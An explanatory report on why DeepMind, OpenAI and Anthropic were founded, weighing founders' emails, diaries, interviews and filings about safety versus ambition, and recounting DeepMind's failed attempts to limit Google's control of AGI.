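# Why DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic Were Founded, and What Safety Meant to Them: The Competing Accounts

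## Background on the three companies and the evidence about their motives

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI systems. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. All three companies say that their founders wanted, at least in part, to make powerful AI go well. Rivals, former colleagues, litigants and reporters have countered that control, credit, money or competition mattered as much or more.

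### Who founded, funded and controls each company

- September 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. Early money came from the venture funds Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures, and from individuals including the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.
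- December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announced itself in a post, *Introducing OpenAI*, with Ilya Sutskever as research director, Greg Brockman as chief technology officer, and Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Those last three, with Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several others, committed $1 billion.
- 2019: OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit in order to raise more capital.
- 2021: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah founded Anthropic. (A photograph in Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) has all seven at the opening bell.) Tallinn was again among the first investors, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. So was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed.
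- April 2023: Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind.
- October 2025: OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.
- November 2026: Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, listed on the Nasdaq exchange. It sold shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) recorded.

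DeepMind's position today is the simplest, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns all of it.

At OpenAI, ownership and control are separate. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the business when the 2025 restructuring closed. Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. Those shares will have changed since, as Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described a further round of investment in November 2026. Regardless of its share, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. Its independence is still open to doubt, because seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the business at the closing. OpenAI promised that a second Foundation director would leave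 that board within a year.

Anthropic has a more unusual arrangement, in which the seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A second special share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who use it to elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold stock without votes. After reading the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the founders will still largely run the company, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

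The three companies have some of the same funders. Musk and Thiel put money into both DeepMind and OpenAI, Tallinn backed DeepMind and Anthropic, and Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic. Nearly all the people who have described one company's motives have some connection to the other two.

### What the founders feared, and why they might build it anyway

Most of the founding arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company defines it differently. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote of systems that reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task".

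Two dangers come up repeatedly. Loss of control is the danger that a very capable AI pursues its own aims and people cannot stop or correct it. Alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend, mainly addresses this danger. Concentration of power is the danger that whoever controls AGI, whether a person, a company or a state, gains unchecked power over everyone else. Alignment does not reduce this second danger and could make it worse, because an AGI that reliably obeys would be more useful to a tyrant.

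The remedies can also conflict. Someone who mainly fears loss of control has a reason to want only a few, careful developers, while someone who mainly fears concentration of power has a reason to want many. People have used the word "safety" for both positions, sometimes within one company.

In notes from a September 2017 call, which OpenAI later published, Sutskever offered one way to state the laboratory's mission: to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Outsiders tend to balk at "by building" because they don't see why anyone would make something that might kill everyone.

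One answer is that if AGI is coming regardless, the group that builds it first will have great influence over how it turns out, so that group should be a careful one. OpenAI made a mild version of this argument in its launch post, saying that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The argument assumes that AGI is coming whether or not the careful group joins the race. But each careful group that joins adds a competitor, and the others may speed up in response, so the assumption becomes truer as more people act on it. The argument also requires founders to judge themselves more trustworthy than their rivals, who can just as easily think the same of themselves.

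Another answer is that researchers can only study the danger in systems that have it. Nobody could test whether a highly capable model deceives its users before such a model existed, and universities can't afford such models. This is a decent argument for having access to systems near the frontier, but a weaker one for pushing the frontier forward or selling the results.

The remaining answer is that having a leading model gives a company influence. Governments listen to it, it can set norms that competitors feel pressure to copy, and it can hire researchers who would otherwise work somewhere less careful. But competition also influences the company. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI.

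Whether or not these arguments are sound, a founder who followed any of them would do what an ambitious person would want to do anyway, which is to raise a lot of money, hire the best people and move fast. The fact that a founder built a leading AI company is therefore almost no evidence of whether fear or ambition drove the decision.

### The evidence and its weaknesses

Official histories are the easiest evidence to find. They include launch posts, company web pages, executives' speeches and the prospectuses that companies file before selling shares. They show what a company wanted a particular audience to believe on a particular date, but they leave out reasons that nobody wished to publish, and companies can edit their web pages. The launch post currently on OpenAI's site says that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), written for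 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, reproduced the press release with the phrase ending "as is possible safely". Perhaps someone edited the post later, or perhaps the two texts differed from the outset; comparing them cannot settle which. The word "safely" matters to anyone asking whether OpenAI's founders set safety above openness in 2015.

A company's statements about risk also depend on their audience. Lichtenberg noticed that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly, and that the company wanted to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". Both can be right, because a warning in a prospectus is partly a legal precaution against investors who may sue over an undisclosed risk, but too vivid a warning might put buyers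 off.

Emails, memos, diaries and contracts written at the time are the best check on later accounts, because the people who wrote them did not know how things would turn out. Many of those about OpenAI became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is a widely used compilation. On November 20, 2015, three weeks before OpenAI opened as a pure nonprofit, Musk told Altman in an email that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" (a C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders). The email shows that at least one founder had a for-profit company in mind before the launch, but Musk was commenting on a proposal about staff pay and stock, so this single line does not establish that there was a plan.

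People also write emails with a particular reader in mind. In June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk an update, since published by OpenAI, saying that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. This is good evidence that Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, thought computing power was decisive, and by implication money. But he was writing to a major donor, which may have influenced what he emphasized.

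The worst problem with these records is that litigants choose what to quote. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers said he had insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the surrounding call notes, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" with the legal form of a company. The fuller passage leaves a very different impression. But OpenAI is also a litigant, and it chose which pages to print, added its own emphasis in red, and left a gap in the middle of one diary entry.

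Diaries are also imperfect evidence, because people can write them before they have made up their minds. In his notes for November 6, 2017, Brockman concluded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a benefit corporation, which is a for-profit form). He also recorded Sutskever's remark that he "can be made happy in the non-profit world", so quoting either line alone would be misleading.

Testimony comes from depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and from the trial itself. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and the opposing lawyer can produce the witness's old emails. But witnesses are often recalling conversations from many years earlier, their own lawyers have prepared them, and "I don't recall" is a safe answer. Many insiders also have a fortune at stake in these companies. By Lichtenberg's figures, each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million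 ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Equity does not make a witness dishonest, but it is a reason to give more weight to testimony that hurts the witness's interests than to testimony that protects them.

Much of what outsiders know about the companies' internal quarrels comes from reporters, whose sources include people who would never speak in public or under oath. How far to trust a story depends on its sources. The New York Times reported that the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, a figure that Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) repeated. The newspaper took the figure from a tax filing, which others can check. Readers can't check an account from an unnamed source, who may have witnessed the events or only heard about them, and may have a grudge or a deal to promote.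 Two articles that carry the same anecdote may also share a source, in which case the second adds no evidence.

People who left a company know how it worked in private, and some gave up money or position to speak. But they are unrepresentative, because contented employees mostly stay. They may also still own shares, work for a competitor, or have signed an exit agreement that limits criticism.

That last difficulty affects the whole subject because so many of the founders became rivals. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) quotes several of OpenAI's founders, who wrote in March 2024 that Musk had "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". They were defendants by then, and Musk had his own AI company, so each side had strong reason to remember the other as the one who wanted control. When a retrospective account disagrees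 with a document from the time, the document usually deserves more trust, provided one has seen enough of it.

### Belief, promise and conduct

Arguments about the three companies often don't distinguish between what the founders believed, what they told donors and recruits, and what they later did. Private notes are evidence of what they believed, launch posts and recruiting pitches record what they promised, and contracts, accounts and share registers record what they did.

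Brockman drew the distinction himself in that same diary entry of November 2017. He wanted a for-profit company, and he did not want to tell Musk that he was committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Neither fact establishes whether he and his colleagues went on to mislead Musk.

When OpenAI launched in 2015, it announced $1 billion in funding. OpenAI (2024) later disclosed in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* that Musk had given the nonprofit less than $45 million and that all the other donors together had given more than $90 million. By these figures, OpenAI received only a small part of the money it had announced. This makes the announcement less credible, although the launch post also said that OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of the sum in the next few years. The shortfall is little evidence of whether the pledges were sincere,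 because the donors may have meant them and later changed their minds, or OpenAI may never have asked for the rest.

Breaking a promise does not prove that it was insincere, since circumstances change. OpenAI says it changed course because AGI turned out to need far more resources than its founders had imagined. But a founder who sincerely feared AGI throughout could still lose a charitable trust case, in which someone is accused of wrongly turning assets given for charity to another use. The outcome depends on the terms of the gift and what happened to the assets.

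A founder can fear AGI, want to be the one who builds it, enjoy the credit and like being rich, all at once, and may not know which motive is strongest. Motives become visible mainly when they conflict, and a founder has to give up money, control or speed to get something else. Anthropic's founders, for example, have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, that will be strong evidence that personal wealth was not their main goal, though for now it is a promise. Their joint voting share lets them keep control however much stock they give away. A critic will see people who wanted power more than money, while the founders can answer that a company with a safety mission needs someone able to defend it against shareholders. The voting arrangement by itself is consistent with both explanations.

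## Why DeepMind was founded in 2010

DeepMind has not faced a lawsuit like Musk's against OpenAI, so much of what outsiders know about its founding comes from interviews people gave long afterwards. People give three accounts of why it was founded. In the first, Demis Hassabis was a scientist who wanted to understand intelligence and then apply it to everything else. In the second, he and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, set out to reach AGI before anyone else could. In the third, fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, shaped the company from the start.

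The accounts overlap, because fear of AGI can be a reason to build it first. They differ on what the founders would have done if they had thought AGI harmless. Founders seeking knowledge or glory would have started much the same company, while those acting mainly out of fear might not have started one.

### Hassabis's long plan

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 profile for the magazine *1843*, traces Hassabis's route to AI. He was a chess prodigy who programmed the hit video game *Theme Park* as a teenager. On a trip to Japan in 1997, he told a board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player. He ran his own game studio from 1998 to 2005, then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he studied memory and imagination. Charles Matthews, who had mentored him as a Go player at Cambridge, recalled that Hassabis already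 thought at 20 that certain things had to be in place before he could work on AI at the level he wanted.

Matthews was recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, after the Go plan had famously come true. But Hassabis's jobs and doctorate are on record, and they make an odd career for someone whose main concern was the danger of AI. They are less useful for telling whether curiosity or ambition drove him. Hodson describes knowledge of the brain as the last thing Hassabis lacked before he could start on AGI, which makes the doctorate look like preparation.

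Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), said at a London event that Hassabis wanted AI to be good for society and that "his primary motivation is scientific discovery", according to the Fortune article *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026). The book gives a more complicated picture. According to *Book review*, a post about it on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis thinks of himself as a pure scientist who hopes to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the child commander in the novel *Ender's Game*, on whom the outcome of a war with an alien species depends. The reviewer sees a tension between these two ideals, which matters for Hassabis's motive because a scientist can be content for someone else to make the discovery, while Ender has to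 be the one in command.

Hassabis also said at the London event that he had known DeepMind would "have the field to ourselves for about four or five years". He was explaining why he had stayed in London, and his point was that American companies were overlooking British talent, so he may only have meant that he could hire good people without much competition. The remark could also be read as a plan to win a race. He was speaking in hindsight, however, and may not have been as sure at the time as he remembered.

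### What Legg wrote before and after the founding

Legg left the best written record of the three. In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Lugano, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), he studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI learns to act optimally in any environment where a general-purpose agent can, but it requires infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Legg used the theory to propose a measure of machine intelligence that scores an agent on how well it achieves goals across a very wide range of environments, giving the simplest ones the most weight.

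Nearly all of the dissertation is technical, but Legg spent three pages at the end of the main text on whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argued that several routes to such machines are open, and that it is not obvious they will all fail. Once someone had demonstrated real general intelligence in a machine, he thought, someone would soon build a bigger one. If that machine could design better machines, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 called an "intelligence explosion". In Legg's view, people would then lose their advantage, because they dominate the earth through intelligence rather than strength. A superintelligent machine could by definition achieve a vast range of goals, so it would come close to having "absolute power". Legg thought that this could lead to great prosperity or to "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He wanted people to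 start preparing well before the machines looked likely, because ethics tends to lag behind technology.

He had little professional reason to write this in 2008, when, as he noted, academics generally avoided the subject. He praised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit concerned with AI risk, as perhaps the premier organisation in the field, and after finishing his doctorate he won a $10,000 prize from its Canadian namesake. The prize is a small reason to discount his praise of the institute, but hardly a reason to discount his argument.

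The year before DeepMind started, Legg proposed a way to deal with the danger in a blog entry, part of which is preserved in the forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. As he understood it, the Singularity Institute believed that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design could be safe. Legg called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that". He preferred a kind of venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. General ideas about safety would develop in the background, and the focus would shift to making a team's design as safe as possible only once that team began to make serious progress.

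The entry is the best single piece of evidence for the third account, though it supports only a weak form of that account. Legg was thinking about how to make AGI safe before he co-founded an AGI company. But he did not conclude that anyone should delay building AGI, and he expected most of the safety work to come late.

Mallaby says that Hassabis and Legg bonded at a lecture that Legg gave in 2009. Legg did give a lecture that year, on October 31, to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Two weeks earlier, the organiser, David Wood, had posted Legg's own summary of it in *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009). The last item was whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Two days after the talk, Wood described the last of its 43 slides in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009). Legg asked his audience to imagine the early 2020s, with very fast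 desktop computers, powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results, and someone would then let them run their programs on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. Legg expected that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then, meaning no worked-out way to make such a machine safe for humanity.

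The Birkbeck talk may or may not be the lecture Mallaby means. Wood did not mention Hassabis, and Legg, then a researcher at UCL, could have spoken elsewhere that year. Even if Hassabis attended, he would have heard far more about how to build a superintelligent machine than about why to fear one. Wood wrote that roughly the first 30 slides, which took around 100 minutes, were about learning algorithms. Hassabis could have become friends with Legg at such a lecture without sharing the worry on the last slide.

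In 2011, with DeepMind under way, Legg answered emailed questions from someone surveying AI experts about risk. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He put the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He was still sceptical of working out safety in advance because nobody yet knew how a human-level AI would work, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem. He also feared that if companies or governments secretly panicked about AI, they might start an arms race.

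The introduction to these answers presented Legg as a researcher and did not mention DeepMind, so they do not read as advertising. When asked which milestone would suggest that human-level AI was within five years, Legg chose a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it had learned between them. This warning sign was very close to DeepMind's own research programme, which used games as its main testing ground at the time.

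Unlike Legg, who asked whether people would survive the technology, Suleyman seems to have asked mainly whom it would help and who would oversee it. Hodson reports that Hassabis, while still at school, told his friend Suleyman that the world needed grand simulations to solve its hardest social problems. According to *The Infinity Machine*, a pitch over a game of poker brought Suleyman into the company. From 2016 Suleyman, whose mother was a nurse in Britain's National Health Service, led a DeepMind division that built software to warn hospital doctors when patients were getting worse. He was also, according to *Book review*, the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board when it bought the company in 2014. The hospital work and the push for a board fit this view of him, but they came years after the founding and by themselves are weak evidence of his motives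 in 2010.

### What the investors thought they were buying

The founders sought money from people who already took AGI seriously. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit, a conference near San Francisco that Peter Thiel funded, because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Legg may have known to look there for funding, since his dissertation listed Thiel among the speakers at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* described the Institute's mission as "lowering the risks" of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities.

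In August 2010, Hassabis gave a talk called "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", which, by Hodson's account, was about method. Some researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought, and others had tried to copy the brain's wiring. Hassabis argued for borrowing the brain's general ways of processing information instead, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them. Hodson mentions no warning about danger in the talk, although the audience would have been very receptive to one. Hassabis had only 20 minutes and a company to fund, which might explain the omission.

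Thiel, by contrast, had said at the 2009 Summit that his biggest worry about the Singularity, the runaway improvement that futurists expect AGI to set off, was that it would take too long to arrive. He provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised. He also liked the investment because it was contrarian, *Book review* adds, and by late 2012 he would put in no more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Most of the first money therefore came from a man who wanted AGI sooner, which counts against the idea that safety-minded backers created DeepMind. It shows little about the founders, who needed money and had few people to ask. Hodson wrote in 2019 that Hassabis had never said publicly why he wanted Thiel in particular, and that Hassabis declined to be interviewed for the article.

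People who heard the pitch learned more than people who read the company's public description. At the Summit, Hassabis spoke openly of building AGI, with DeepMind's name on his opening slide, and he later outlined a plan to pay for the company's research by designing games. The public mission statement was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of AGI or any danger from it. Hodson reported that DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. If the founders already felt that way in 2010, they would have left both out of the mission statement whether or not they were worried, so the omission is poor evidence that they were unworried.

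According to *Book review*, Musk bragged about his stake in DeepMind to Google's co-founder Larry Page, which may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. Musk later became alarmed about Hassabis, which is part of OpenAI's story.

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, is the investor who best fits the account based on fear, and a record from the time is consistent with his later description of his motive. In May 2011 he spoke to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the two edited a paraphrased transcript together. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) records that the Singularity Institute had first brought the problem of friendly AI to Tallinn's attention, and that he had found that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". Twelve years later he told the news site Semafor that he had invested in companies such as DeepMind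 because he believed the technology was a threat, and that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he now thinks the strategy failed.

### How the story drifts

Later accounts have nevertheless exaggerated Tallinn's role. When a writer stated that Tallinn and Thiel had funded DeepMind, Tallinn objected that he had not taken part in the first round. His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He called the statement "moderately misleading", which seems fair. He did fund DeepMind, but the statement implies that a backer who feared AI helped fund its founding alongside Thiel, who paid for most of it. Tallinn has some interest in the correction, since people often ask him why he invests in a technology he considers so dangerous, and a smaller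 stake is easier to defend, but he also gave up credit for spotting DeepMind first.

Something similar happened to Legg's words. The widely read *Superintelligence FAQ* says that Legg "has said in interviews" that he believes superintelligent AI will be "something approaching" absolute power. The phrase is in his 2008 dissertation, but as part of a conditional claim that if anything ever approaches absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close. He may have repeated it later in an interview. Still, a reader of the FAQ would take it for a statement by a DeepMind executive, although he first wrote it as a student with no company to promote.

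Accounts differ even about the lecture. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, says Hassabis and Legg met there, while Hodson says only that they met at UCL. The founding date also varies. Hodson gives November 15, 2010, other accounts give September, and Hassabis was showing the company's logo in August.

The change to the date is harmless, but the changes to Tallinn's role and to the lecture make the safety story tidier by moving a worried investor or a frightening lecture closer to the founding. This could happen without anyone lying, because a writer explaining DeepMind's reputation for safety will naturally keep the details that explain it and leave out the rest.

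### Mallaby's claim and his critics

Mallaby's claim that concern about safety is older than DeepMind is true of Legg. The dissertation, the blog entry and the Birkbeck talk all predate the company and don't rely on anyone's memory. The evidence for Hassabis is much later. Mallaby said in The Progress Network's *Can We Achieve “Super Abundance” Without AI Doom?* that he first asked Hassabis for access in 2022, the week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The interviews for the book therefore took place after AI had become a public obsession, when the head of a leading laboratory had good reason to recall worrying early.

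Evidence from the time supports some of those recollections. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a listener's summary of a podcast, describes DeepMind as a project that was meant to take 20 years from 2010. On December 31, 2011, Legg publicly repeated a forecast for human-level AGI that centred on 2025 to 2028, so the founders have not adjusted their timetable in hindsight.

The most important recollection has no such support. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton", a single project with no serious rival, offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on creating superintelligence safely, in a blend of the Manhattan Project and Ender's space station. If he already thought this in 2010, then the second and third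 accounts are the same, because building superintelligence first and without rivals was the safety plan. But Mallaby says only that the idea came up in conversation from time to time. It could also appeal strongly to an ambitious man for reasons unrelated to safety, since he would run the research centre.

Reviewers have mostly liked the book. The reviews reproduced in Penguin's *The Infinity Machine* include the Financial Times calling it "the most insightful portrait of Hassabis to date", though publishers choose favourable quotes. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, found it engaging and noted the almost religious scale of Hassabis's ambition. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026) was less favourable, observing that Britain likes its scientists humble and that Hassabis "obligingly fits the bill". Mallaby's closeness to Hassabis gives sceptics some reason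 for doubt. At the London event, he vouched for Hassabis's values partly because he had run into old friends whose children went to the same school as Hassabis's.

A sceptic could go further and treat the safety story as the way the founders like to see themselves, or as a recruiting pitch, though the recruiting explanation does not fit the early years very well. The public mission statement left out danger, Hassabis's Summit talk was about neuroscience, and Legg gave his gloomiest answers without mentioning that he had a company. The employees Hodson spoke to in 2019 praised the research agenda and the freedom from academic pressures. A sense of mission certainly helped DeepMind hire, but for most staff that mission seems to have been science.

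Self-image is harder to rule out, because a person can have this motive without trying to impress anyone else. Someone who believes he is the right person to bring AGI into the world will also want to think he took the dangers seriously from the beginning, and he may be sincere about both. The LessWrong reviewer suggests testing this against what Hassabis did. He gave up much of his control to Google, partly because he disliked spending time on fundraising, and so seemed to choose life as a scientist over the role of Ender. That choice fits the first account better than the other two, although he also wanted Google's computing power, which anyone trying to reach AGI would have needed.

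Hassabis now gives safety a prominent place. In April 2026 he spoke of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race, and he called for more international cooperation. He places himself "in the middle" between people who see no risk and people who see a great deal. Asked at Stanford's business school in June how the plan to solve intelligence had gone, he said that its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps" (Stanford GSB, 2026). He was harder on himself with Mallaby. According to TBPN Digest, he told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. This admission is more persuasive than the "gnawing feeling" because it reflects badly on him. But he made it more than a decade after the founding, so it is much better evidence of what he wants now than of what he wanted in 2010.

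## DeepMind's attempts to limit Google's control of its most powerful AI

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman gave up their shares but tried to stop Google from gaining sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built. They kept trying in various ways until 2021, but failed. People still disagree about whether they were trying to protect the world from a badly governed AGI or to keep control of it themselves.

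### The terms of the sale

DeepMind's founders had potential buyers other than Google. Parmy Olson, the journalist who first reported in 2021 that the effort to limit Google's control had failed, told the podcast Keen On America in 2024 that big technology companies were offering DeepMind's scientists two or three times their salaries. Hassabis concluded that he would have to take money from one of those companies or sell to one. Facebook offered $800 million, but the founders also wanted an ethics board, with some independent members, that would have legal control of AGI once it existed. According to Olson, Mark Zuckerberg refused this condition, and Google bought DeepMind for $650 million because it accepted.

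*Book review* takes from Mallaby's biography different reasons for Hassabis's choice of Google. Hassabis turned Facebook down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company, and Hassabis preferred Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. All these reasons could be true, but only Olson's concerns safety.

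In both versions, the founders turned down a higher bid. Hassabis owned 21% of DeepMind, according to a regulatory filing cited in *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"* (Dastin, 2025). On Olson's figures, the choice therefore cost him about $30 million on paper. He still became very rich, but this is decent evidence that he cared about something more than the price.

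Hodson gave the most detailed account of the safety condition. He reported that Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers, in the year before the acquisition. It stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and put DeepMind's core AGI technology, once it existed, under a panel called the Ethics Board. His source was one person familiar with the transaction, who insisted that the board was not a cosmetic concession. A second source told him that all three founders sat on it. If so, the agreement limited Google's control of AGI partly by giving power over it to the people building it.

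Olson says that the ethics board "never actually happened". She and Hodson may be describing the same arrangement, because a board that gained power only when AGI arrived would have had little to do before then. There was also no agreed test for when AGI had arrived. Until then, Google owned DeepMind's shares and funded it. The founders evidently thought the contract was insufficient, since they spent the following years looking for something stronger.

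### The meeting at SpaceX

A safety board met in August 2015 at the offices of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk attended, as did Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the networking site LinkedIn. The meeting ended without agreement. Four months later, both men were among the backers of OpenAI, a rival to DeepMind.

*Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis had invited both men in good faith, and that they used what they learned there about DeepMind's research "to double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story. Musk was a strange choice of overseer, because he had tried to buy DeepMind the year before and, by Mallaby's account, was still bitter about losing.

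The episode weakened the case for outside oversight. In 2015, few people both took AGI seriously and knew enough about it to supervise it, and most of them had money or ambitions in the field. Google's executives could reasonably conclude that an outsider on DeepMind's board might become a competitor.

### Project Mario

Google reorganised itself in 2015 as a group of companies under a new parent, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of those companies, as Google's self-driving car unit, Waymo, soon did. Three people told Dastin that Alphabet executives, including Ruth Porat, then chief financial officer, opposed the idea, arguing that AI was too strategic to separate from Google. DeepMind's only customer was Google, whereas Waymo could expect many.

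The founders kept negotiating, in talks known as Project Mario. Mallaby's biography is the main account of the plans. It probably reflects the founders' view of them, because Mallaby relied heavily on Hassabis.

One plan was a "3-3-3" board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed and each voted as a bloc, the side that won over two independents would have prevailed. The independents could therefore have checked Google, or the founders when Google objected, but they could not have blocked a decision that both groups supported, including one to move fast. Much would also have depended on who picked the independents, because if the founders had filled those seats with allies, they would have had six of the nine votes.

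The founders also proposed turning DeepMind into a "global interest company", using a British legal form called the company limited by guarantee. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company closes with debts. Charities often use this form because there are no shares that could be sold to a new owner. The founders' version would also have paid no dividends. Alphabet, as DeepMind's only shareholder, could replace its directors at any time. It would have lost that power under the new form, but kept a great deal of influence for as long as it supplied the money and the computers.

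To reduce that dependence, the founders planned to seek $5 billion in pledges from outsiders. Hoffman committed $1 billion, which is surprising if Hassabis really felt double-crossed by him about two years earlier. Either the anger had faded or Hassabis needed the money badly enough to overlook it.

The pledges would have made a threat to leave more believable. Google owned DeepMind's technology but could not make the researchers stay, and Hodson thought their loyalty to Hassabis gave him considerable power over Google, DeepMind's sole shareholder. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, so the $5 billion its founders hoped to raise would have covered losses of that size for more than a decade. But costs then rose steeply, and filings described by Dastin show that DeepMind has since used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses, nearly twice that amount. An independent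 DeepMind would probably have had to go back to a large technology company for money within a few years. OpenAI's founders, who were arguing about their own structure in the same period, had run into the same problem.

### How the talks ended

In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that the company planned to break away from Google, according to three people who spoke to Dastin. Google then undercut the announcement. By this time Hassabis had lost some of his protection within Google's leadership. Olson told Keen On America that Google's co-founder Larry Page had let DeepMind do largely as it pleased because he trusted Hassabis. But Page had handed the running of Google to Sundar Pichai. *Book review* mentions significant tension between Pichai and Hassabis around 2017.

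The two sides came closest to a deal in 2018, when they had a term sheet (a preliminary summary of the main terms), but the deal collapsed. The term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years, an average of $1.5 billion a year, or roughly four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. The founders were therefore asking Google to pay much more for DeepMind while giving up much of its control over the company.

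In November of the same year, Google took over Suleyman's health division. Hodson found that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", and critics thought the takeover broke that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the transfer did not let Google use the data in other products. Even so, Suleyman's public assurance had turned out to depend on decisions Google could make.

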